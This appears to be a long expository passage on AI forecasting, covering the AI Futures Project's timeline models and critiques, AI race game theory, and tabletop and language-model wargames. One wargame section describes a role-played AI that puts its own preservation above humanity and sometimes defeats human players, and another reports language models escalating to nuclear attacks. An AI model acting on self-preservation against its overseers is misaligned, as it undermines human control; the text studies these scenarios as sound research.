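In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the timelines calculation, and that curve in particular, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the superexponential version, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The rule therefore makes the horizon infinite after 45 months, whatever systems can do today.

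titotal also complained that the starting value hardly mattered. The reason follows from the same arithmetic. After n doublings, the elapsed time is 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, from two very different starting points.

| Time horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
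|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

A system that could manage only one-second tasks would be 900 times worse by this measure, yet it would reach the target just five months later under the superexponential rule, compared with almost four years later under the exponential rule. Because the superexponential forecast barely responds to present ability, it depends mostly on the choice of curve and the length of the next doubling.

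In the third objection, titotal argued that the curve was a poor match to METR's earlier measurements, which might otherwise have justified it. One of the forecasters largely gave up the appeal to data in an online discussion, *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*. He wrote that the measurements did little to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth, and that the reasons for the faster curve were mainly conceptual. The original forecast had given the two equal weight.

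The conceptual reason is that AI systems should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Their time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. This supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't determine when the bend starts or how sharp it is. A horizon that doubled steadily until 2045 and then shot up would satisfy the same argument. The 10 per cent reduction was therefore a judgement, and the early forecast depended heavily on it.

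Lifland and Kokotajlo, who answered for the forecasters, accepted several smaller points. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of their model, and they dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on comparing companies' internal and public systems. They also agreed that the RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend, and thought it plausible that they should remove RE-Bench from the calculation. They paid titotal a $500 bounty but still defended the model's main conclusions and the decision to publish it. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that some of the criticisms helped in developing the model's replacement.

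### The AI Futures Model, from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project released the replacement in December 2025. It uses one set of equations to model both timelines and takeoff, from the present to the limits of intelligence. The group describes three stages, defined by what AI can do, but the same equations apply in all of them.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this system requires, the forecasters first choose the time horizon it would have at an 80 per cent success rate. They then estimate how METR's time horizon has risen with effective compute and extend that curve to the chosen horizon. The simulation projects computing power, staff and software progress to find when a company reaches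 that level of effective compute.

The trend in time horizons over calendar time can therefore slow down if companies can no longer increase their computing power at the same rate, or speed up if AI helps with the research. Users can also choose whether the curve itself is exponential, superexponential or slower than exponential.

METR supplies the measured horizons, but the horizon needed for an Automated Coder is a judgement. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. Those horizons are just over ten doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice between them moves the forecast date by almost three and a half years.

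**Automating research taste.** Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which questions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. The AI Futures Project calls this ability research taste. Better coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has to wait for computers to run them. With better research taste, it can make more progress from each experiment.

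The inputs to the second stage are how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches the best human researcher's and which makes human researchers unnecessary. If computing power for experiments is scarce, automated coding speeds up research only modestly, and the stage can take years.

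**From automated research to superintelligence.** After that point, AI does all the research, and the simulation tracks how this affects later systems. One milestone, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For artificial superintelligence, the system's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as their lead over the median professional. The simulation estimates these general abilities very roughly from research ability. In some runs, superintelligence arrives only months after the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the acceleration fades, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

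The fastest runs usually contain what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more value top researchers get from a chosen experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio of each doubling time to the previous one is b. If b is below 1, the doublings get faster, as they did in the simpler loop when the returns ratio r was above 1.

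If the first doubling takes six months, the number b makes an enormous difference.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 70% as long as the last (b = 0.7) | 17 months | 19 months |
| 20% longer than the last (b = 1.2) | 45 months | 13 years |

The median b was about 0.7 in the AI 2027 takeoff model and is 1.2 in the new model. About 38 per cent of the new model's simulations have a b below 1, and 17 per cent have a b at or below the old median. Progress is faster in the full simulation than in the table because the simulation also includes growing computing power and some help from better coding.

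The forecast became less aggressive mainly because the forecasters changed how they estimate the speed at which AI's taste in choosing experiments improves. They looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary human performance to the best human performance in other activities. This bases the estimate partly on data, but someone still has to judge whether choosing experiments resembles those activities. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

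The runs also sample related inputs jointly, which the simplest Monte Carlo programs do not do. In runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at taste too. Of the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 per cent have a b below the old median, roughly twice the share among all simulations. An early date for automatic coding therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely in the model. Kokotajlo was not sure that this held in reality, because a later takeoff would begin with far more computing power.

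### Why the new model's date was five years later

With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Revised settings, mainly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | New data and judgement |
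| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | 2 years | Corrected equations |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New judgement |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year | New equation |

Part of the two-year correction concerns diminishing returns. In the old model, the forecasters had assumed without noticing that software progress never got harder, so a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate.

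The old model also overestimated how much partly capable systems would speed up research. It interpolated speed-ups on a logarithmic scale, so if a superhuman coder would make research nine times as fast, a system halfway there in effective compute would make it three times as fast. The AI Futures Project replaced this with a curve that gives intermediate systems smaller speed-ups. The old intermediate values had also been inflated by a programming bug, which accounted for about half of the difference between the old and new speed-ups.

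Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from measured 80 per cent horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted. Changes to the model's equations accounted for most of the rest. Headlines that presented the new model as a delay to doomsday could suggest that AI itself had slowed by years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that such articles contained substantial errors.

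The forecasters also adjust the model's results using their own judgment. In April 2025, the model's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030. He had added time for mistakes he might not know about, and later thought he had been right to do so. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder with his settings, but his own was mid-2032. (The group's next update lists his own median as early 2032.) He again allowed for unknown errors, and also for the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow AI progress.

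For takeoff, Lifland adjusted the model's result in the other direction, using his own judgement to raise the chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. His main reason was that the equations omit the feedback loops from automating chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Davidson and Epoch AI had tried to include these loops, but their models described software research in less detail.

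Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median was late 2029. When growth in time horizons was changed from superexponential to exponential and his other settings were kept, the model gave 2034. If he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months, it gave 2030. The assumption of superexponential growth, which titotal had criticised, still made the median five years earlier, although users could now see and change it.

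### Faster benchmarks in spring, new anchors in summer

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier, putting Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder in mid-2028 and Lifland's in mid-2030. The equations had not changed much, but METR had published a revised version of its time-horizon tests, and several new AI models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. In December, Kokotajlo had thought the trend would probably slow within a year or two because companies could not keep expanding one kind of training at the same pace, but the early 2026 measurements showed no sign of a slowdown.

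The changes also relied on judgement. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland chose 4.5.

In a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's faster doubling time matters more than his lower target. A one-hour horizon that doubles steadily every 5.5 months reaches three working years in 69 months. Lowering the target to one working year saves about 9 months, and shortening the doubling time to four months then saves another 16. The full model uses a different curve, so these are not the sizes of their contributions to his actual forecast, but a small change in the doubling time has a large effect when many doublings remain.

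In August, the AI Futures Project changed how the model sets the level of ability needed for an Automated Coder. The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons because they were unsure which horizon was long enough, or whether any finite one was, and because different assumptions about the shape of the curve led to vastly different dates. They added two other anchors, coding uplift and revenue, and each forecaster chose how to weight the three.

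Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

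The estimate of today's uplift is much less certain than the arithmetic.

| Current uplift | Basis | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which probably understates the effect | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic employees in April 2026 | 13 |

Unlike the superexponential curve in the AI 2027 model, this method is sensitive to the starting value. Evidence about how much AI helps engineers today can therefore change the forecast considerably, which is an advantage if the evidence is sound. But employees may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. A constant exaggeration would distort the starting value more than the doubling time, while growing enthusiasm could distort both.

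The revenue anchor uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to measure than productivity, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies sell to customers.

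Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. However, he had chosen the important settings for each method himself, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set up each method without knowing the others' results.

The August version also simulated the training run of the leading AI system explicitly. In earlier versions, better algorithms could help before a company had trained a new system with them. This change to the equations, a practical version of Ord's point about generation time, made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the other direction, Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how much taste matters because of early results from a new test of research taste.

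Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, made his adjustments outside the model's equations. He lowered the simulated probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent. In some runs he imposed maximum durations for the later steps because the model omits faster chip production. He also imposed a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs to allow for unmodelled delays.

Overall, the forecasters' dates moved only slightly earlier in August. All of these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments or anyone else. Previously, the group's supplementary notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates, even if every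 technical setting is right.

### November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

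In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In the August model, the probability that AI would speed up progress that much by November had been less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's.

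Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of progress comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, and half from better software. Software progress then has to become 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.7 times as fast. If experiments also limit the research, researchers' productivity has to rise by more than 2.4 times.

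The group now forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several simple extrapolations as well as the large model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported speed-up of researchers, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |
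| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Rise in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row comes from filtering. The forecasters ran the existing model many times, kept the runs that matched the new estimate, and looked at what happened next in those. If 300 of 10,000 runs matched, only those 300 would affect the result. This is a reasonable way to learn from new data as long as the equations are right. The matching runs tend to have settings that make AI unusually good at speeding up research, so they also reach full automation unusually soon.

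But a probability below 4 per cent can also mean that the equations contain an error. The surviving runs would then be the ones whose extreme settings happen to compensate for the error, and their later course could be misleading. Lifland and colleagues treat the surprise as evidence that the model was wrong. They considered changes to its settings and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion about the cause.

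When the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date became later than February 2027. Runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November often grow faster than the two figures together imply. The filter also treats 1.7 as known, though METR's range would allow anything from about 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation.

All the forecasters now thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The next table shows the medians of the two forecasters with the longest records. The milestone changes halfway down the table, and a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder of the two to reach.

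| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What mainly moved the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New equations |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data, with some new judgements |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New anchors and equations, with little net change |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | New data from METR |

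The November change is based on data that outsiders can't fully inspect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up its research, but said it was hard to know by how much. The removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This omission matters because bottlenecks determine whether an early speed-up continues.

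The same report can also support different forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thought people should have made much of the update months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 per cent, although the speed-up from AI now appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario.

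In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published on 21 November, the technology writer Naam cited contrary evidence from other companies. Data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI showed that it completed much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 had predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR had measured the acceleration.

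## Simulating the companies and governments involved

The equations behind the AI Futures Project's forecast dates don't include companies that might delay a release or governments that might forbid one, so the forecasters would have to add any slowdown by hand. Some researchers have represented these decision-makers in mathematical games, while others have had people or language models play their roles.

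### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

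Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters relative to precautions. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any fully safe rival, however skilled. If µ is 10, dropping them makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference in skill.

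Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team gains only from its own success, so it wants to maximise its chance of finishing first multiplied by the chance that its AI works.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.505, but its AI would work only 99 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning with an AI that works would be slightly below 0.5. Neither team gains by cutting safety, so there is no risk of disaster.

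In another case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. If the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with capability c that aims for a score of t therefore wins with probability t. It has to set its safety at c − t, so its expected pay-off is t(c − t). This is highest when t is c/2, so the best reply is also to set safety at half of capability. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety of 2/3, so the risk of disaster is one in three.

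If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader has to stop the runner-up from overtaking. Losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it would accept any risk short of certain disaster. The leader therefore lowers its safety to the size of its lead, so that the runner-up could catch up only by dropping its own safety to zero. The average risk rises to 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

For teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know neither capability, 20 per cent if each knows only its own, and 60 per cent if each knows both. When one team is far ahead, though, full information can be safer than partial information. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader can be completely safe without losing if it knows both capabilities, but takes a 10 per cent risk if it knows only its own.

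The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these average risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Letting them know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own raises the risk in some cases and lowers it in others. Adding competitors usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that situation, with e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely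 weak.

Nobody has measured e or µ for real AI companies, and the results in the table depend heavily on them. The finding about information also depends on the model's assumption that teams can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Real companies and governments could use the same information to check that everyone was keeping to an agreement, but the model's equilibrium doesn't allow for agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. Their result is therefore a weak argument for keeping capability tests secret, though it does give good reason to ask how competitors would react if the tests were published.

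### Teams that copy the winners

People who run companies notice which competitors are doing well, though they may not calculate equilibria. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 teams that copy successful behaviour.

The teams meet in pairs for races of W rounds. In each round, they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speed. The team that finishes the race first takes a much larger prize B. A safe team pays a cost in every round. An unsafe team avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Inspectors may also catch it, and it then loses that round's benefit. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

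From time to time, a team compares its average pay-off with another's. It copies the other team's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where d is the other team's average pay-off minus its own and β is the strength of imitation. With β at 0.1, a team has about a 73 per cent chance of copying a rival whose average pay-off is 10 higher. Very occasionally, a team tries a new strategy at random.

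In a short race, the final prize is so much larger than the benefits from each round that those benefits can be ignored. If B is 10,000, W is 100 and s is 1.5, two safe teams share a prize worth 100 a round, so each earns 50. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, which raises each share to 75 a round. But if p is 0.6, each team keeps its share only 40 per cent of the time, so it earns 30 a round on average. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster.

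| Average pay-off per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

Each team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe. If one of 100 safe teams turns unsafe, all the others end up copying it about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if teams copied each other regardless of pay-offs. Once every team is unsafe, each earns 30 instead of 50. A lone safe team among 99 unsafe ones has practically no chance of reversing this.

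Han and colleagues found that, in short races generally, teams do better if they all play safe than if they all take risks when p is above 1 − 1/s. Imitation favours safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, teams face a dilemma where imitation leads them to take risks, although they would all do better playing safe. Allowing teams to start safe and then match their rival changes neither threshold, but having more than two teams in a race widens the range of p that produces the dilemma.

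Penalties help within that range. In the example, safe behaviour tends to spread if unsafe teams are fined more than 20 a round. If p is 0.2, however, two unsafe teams earn 60 each and two safe ones earn 50. A fine would have to exceed 65 to change behaviour, and it would leave everyone with less. If p is above 0.78, safety spreads without any fine. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports a similar result from later work, in which sanctioning all unsafe conduct in a short race can suppress beneficial innovation.

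Long races can have the opposite problem. Suppose the prize is a million rounds away, so the teams care mainly about each round's benefit of 4. Safety reduces a team's payoff by 1 a round, inspectors catch unsafe teams half the time, and p is 0.2.

| Average pay-off per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe team | 0.96 | 1.2 |

A team now does better by being safe, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, but two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones. If the inspections stopped, unsafe conduct would spread and each team would get a payoff of 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policy should encourage risk-taking.

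That advice depends on defining welfare as the teams' average pay-off. Without inspections, the two teams together earn 3.2 a round instead of 2, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a disaster. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by the equivalent of more than 3 a round, the gain would disappear. Han and colleagues tested a version in which the racers share the damage, but it still leaves out people outside the race. This omission makes the advice hard to use for a technology that might harm everyone.

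The dilemma in short races also depends on the assumption that a safe team gets none of the final prize when its rival is unsafe, even if the rival has a disaster on the way. If the surviving team took the whole prize instead, a team could win by being cautious. With s still at 1.5 and independent disasters, the range in which the dilemma occurs would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to 0.58–0.59. Whether a careful company would take over the market after a competitor's accident is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on the kind of accident, since a regulator might shut down the whole industry.

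The basic model also lets every team race against and copy every other team. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) runs the same race on networks where a few teams have many more connections than the rest. This inequality reduces the conflict between private and collective interests, and a regulator can influence the whole population by focusing on the few well-connected teams. Because only a handful of companies lead AI development, this conclusion may be closer to the real situation than one based on a hundred equal teams.

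### People in the roles

Teams in these games can only choose between safety and speed. People who play the parts themselves can also negotiate, bluff, leak secrets and think of options the modeller left out.

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose how to compete or cooperate as AI advances, and facilitators decide what follows from their actions. The facilitators ran 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They saw players make international agreements and then struggle to keep them working. Cybersecurity was a recurring problem, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game.

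These observations come mostly from the people who ran the games, so they depend on what those people noticed and remembered. The rules also affect which events recur. The exercise is about an AI race between rival states and companies, so the frequency of races in it is weak evidence of whether real governments would start one. The players' attempts to escape a race are more informative, because the designers didn't write those moves in advance.

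The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part in the session that Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The roles included the US president, the president's chief of staff and one representing everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI abilities increased at the pace of the published scenario whatever the players did.

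In Adler's game, dice rolls determined the AI's initial values, producing an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity. Adler then had to devise its plans, and he pointed out that a real superintelligence could probably have devised better ones. Any exercise in which a person plays a superintelligence has this problem. The game can show that an AI wins with an ordinary plan, but a human victory doesn't show that people could defeat a superintelligence, because they faced only plans devised by a person.

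A game master also has to rule quickly on whether an unexpected plan works, and the odds on the dice are a design choice. If five of a die's six faces meant that the AI had hostile values, most sessions would involve a hostile AI whatever the players decided.

In one version of the exercise, a competent US government that was deeply worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, the competent and worried government was China's, which had much less leverage over the leading companies, and the AIs won easily. The comparison suggests that it matters which government takes the risk seriously. But each version was played only once, and the designers had decided beforehand which government would be competent and worried.

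Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027*, and later players used its timetable, so the exercises are not independent evidence for the scenario either. If those players find that governments react too slowly, this is partly because the timetable gives governments only a few rounds to react.

The research organisation RAND has taken a more repeatable approach. In its Two Moonshots exercise, participants act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. They discuss options that their staffs present, receive further news in a second turn, and recommend a course of action. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of this exercise. A companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and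 colleagues (2025) covers four runs of another exercise, Robot Insurgency.

Because every group faces the same opening, differences between runs come from the players and their discussions. China's moonshot is part of this fixed opening, so the exercise can be used to study how Americans might respond to a race, but not whether China would enter one.

Even perfect agreement among a few groups is limited evidence of what similar groups would do. If all six groups made the same recommendation, the share of similar groups that would make it could still be as low as about 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With four groups, it could be as low as 47 per cent. Likewise, something that never happened in 43 games could still happen in up to 7 per cent of similar games.

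Those limits apply only to more games with the same rules and the same sort of players, and organisers rarely pick players at random. In *AGI Animals Wargame*, an adaptation of the *AI 2027* exercise for the animal welfare movement, the organisers chose participants for their potential influence and matched them to roles by expertise. That is sensible if the aim is to prepare those people, but it makes the results a poor guide to how a different group would behave. The organisers also revised the game after earlier sessions to make it run more smoothly.

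A single session can still refute a claim that something can't happen. If a plan for pausing AI development assumes that no company would move its computers abroad, and one player does so in the second round, the plan has a gap regardless of how often players would find it.

### Language models as players

Officials have little time for games, while a language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models govern eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. In each turn, a country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. They tested five models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations: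 a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated conflicts, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm was the most dangerous.

The game gave the models no numerical pay-offs, but Rivera and colleagues had to choose weights to score the results. They counted an act of military posturing as 4 points, a violent attack as 28 and a nuclear attack as 60. With these weights, one nuclear attack is worse than ten acts of posturing, by 60 to 40. If the weights instead rose by one point per level, from 1 for posturing to 4 for a nuclear attack, the ten acts of posturing would be worse, by 10 to 4. A ranking of models by average score therefore depends on the weights, although the observation that models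 sometimes used nuclear weapons does not.

The following year, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple, non-technical changes to how people use the models in a wargame of this type. Escalation fell substantially, which the paper presents as a reason not to restrict such models in national security work. The result also makes these games less reliable as evidence about real crises, because it suggests that the escalation in the original game depended partly on how the models were used and not only on the situation.

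Agreement between model players is also much weaker evidence than agreement between people. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, copies of one model governed all eight countries, so an arms race between them was partly a model reacting to itself. Different companies' models are not fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same text. If the choices of five models had a correlation of 0.8, the standard formula for correlated samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), would give them about as much weight as 1.2 independent models. Running each model a thousand times would measure its tendencies precisely but would not raise that number.

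The shared text may itself lean towards conflict, partly because crises that officials settle quietly leave less of a written record. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, and that the models may have absorbed this emphasis.

To find out whether the models behave like people, researchers need to have people play the same game. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made fairly similar choices overall, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among team members, the simulated members agreed far too readily. Describing these members as pacifists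 or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result.

This last finding is a strong reason not to use the models as stand-ins for people. Models could match the average choice of a group of experts because similar crises appear in their training text. But these models did not respond to differences in character, which they would need to do to predict what happens when a different president or chief executive takes over.

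Races between AI companies would allow a cleaner test, because the incentives are easy to vary. Researchers could have models and people play the two-team race from *Racing to the Precipice*. Some runs would change µ, and others would change only the story, describing the teams as bakeries instead of AI laboratories. Players who respond to incentives should choose more safety as µ rises and ignore the change of story. If the people did this but the models responded to the story and ignored µ, the models' agreement with one another would be evidence about what people have written on AI races.

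## Exploring many futures instead of predicting one

A researcher who varies µ in a simulated race learns how the outcome depends on µ without claiming to know its value for real companies. Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, called this use of models exploratory modelling. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) defines it as the use of computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems, and notes that people often confuse it with building a model to predict. Engineers can predict how a bridge will bend because the physics is well established and they can test the steel. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a singularity, so an exploratory modeller runs the model with many combinations of assumptions and records which ones lead to which kinds of outcome, without treating any run as the forecast.

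### Which assumptions lead where

The equation for self-improving software is one example. The table gives the number of months from full automation to the singularity for five values of the returns ratio r and four initial doubling times, with β held at 1.01.

| Initial doubling time | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.4 | r = 1.6 | r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | never | 21 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
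| 4.5 months | never | 32 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 6 months | never | 43 | 21 | 14 | 11 |
| 9 months | never | 64 | 32 | 21 | 16 |

A government might want to know what would produce a singularity within two years. Twelve of the 20 runs reach one in that time, and 11 of those have an r of at least 1.4. Scenario discovery uses a classification algorithm to find simple rules such as "r is at least 1.4". A person can find this rule by eye in 20 runs, but would need the algorithm for a hundred thousand runs with 20 uncertain inputs.

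Analysts judge such a rule by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all runs of interest that the rule captures, and density is the share of captured runs that are of interest. The rule "r is at least 1.4" captures 12 runs, 11 of them fast, so its coverage and density are both 92 per cent. Adding "and the initial doubling time is at most 6 months" raises the density to 100 per cent but lowers the coverage to 75 per cent.

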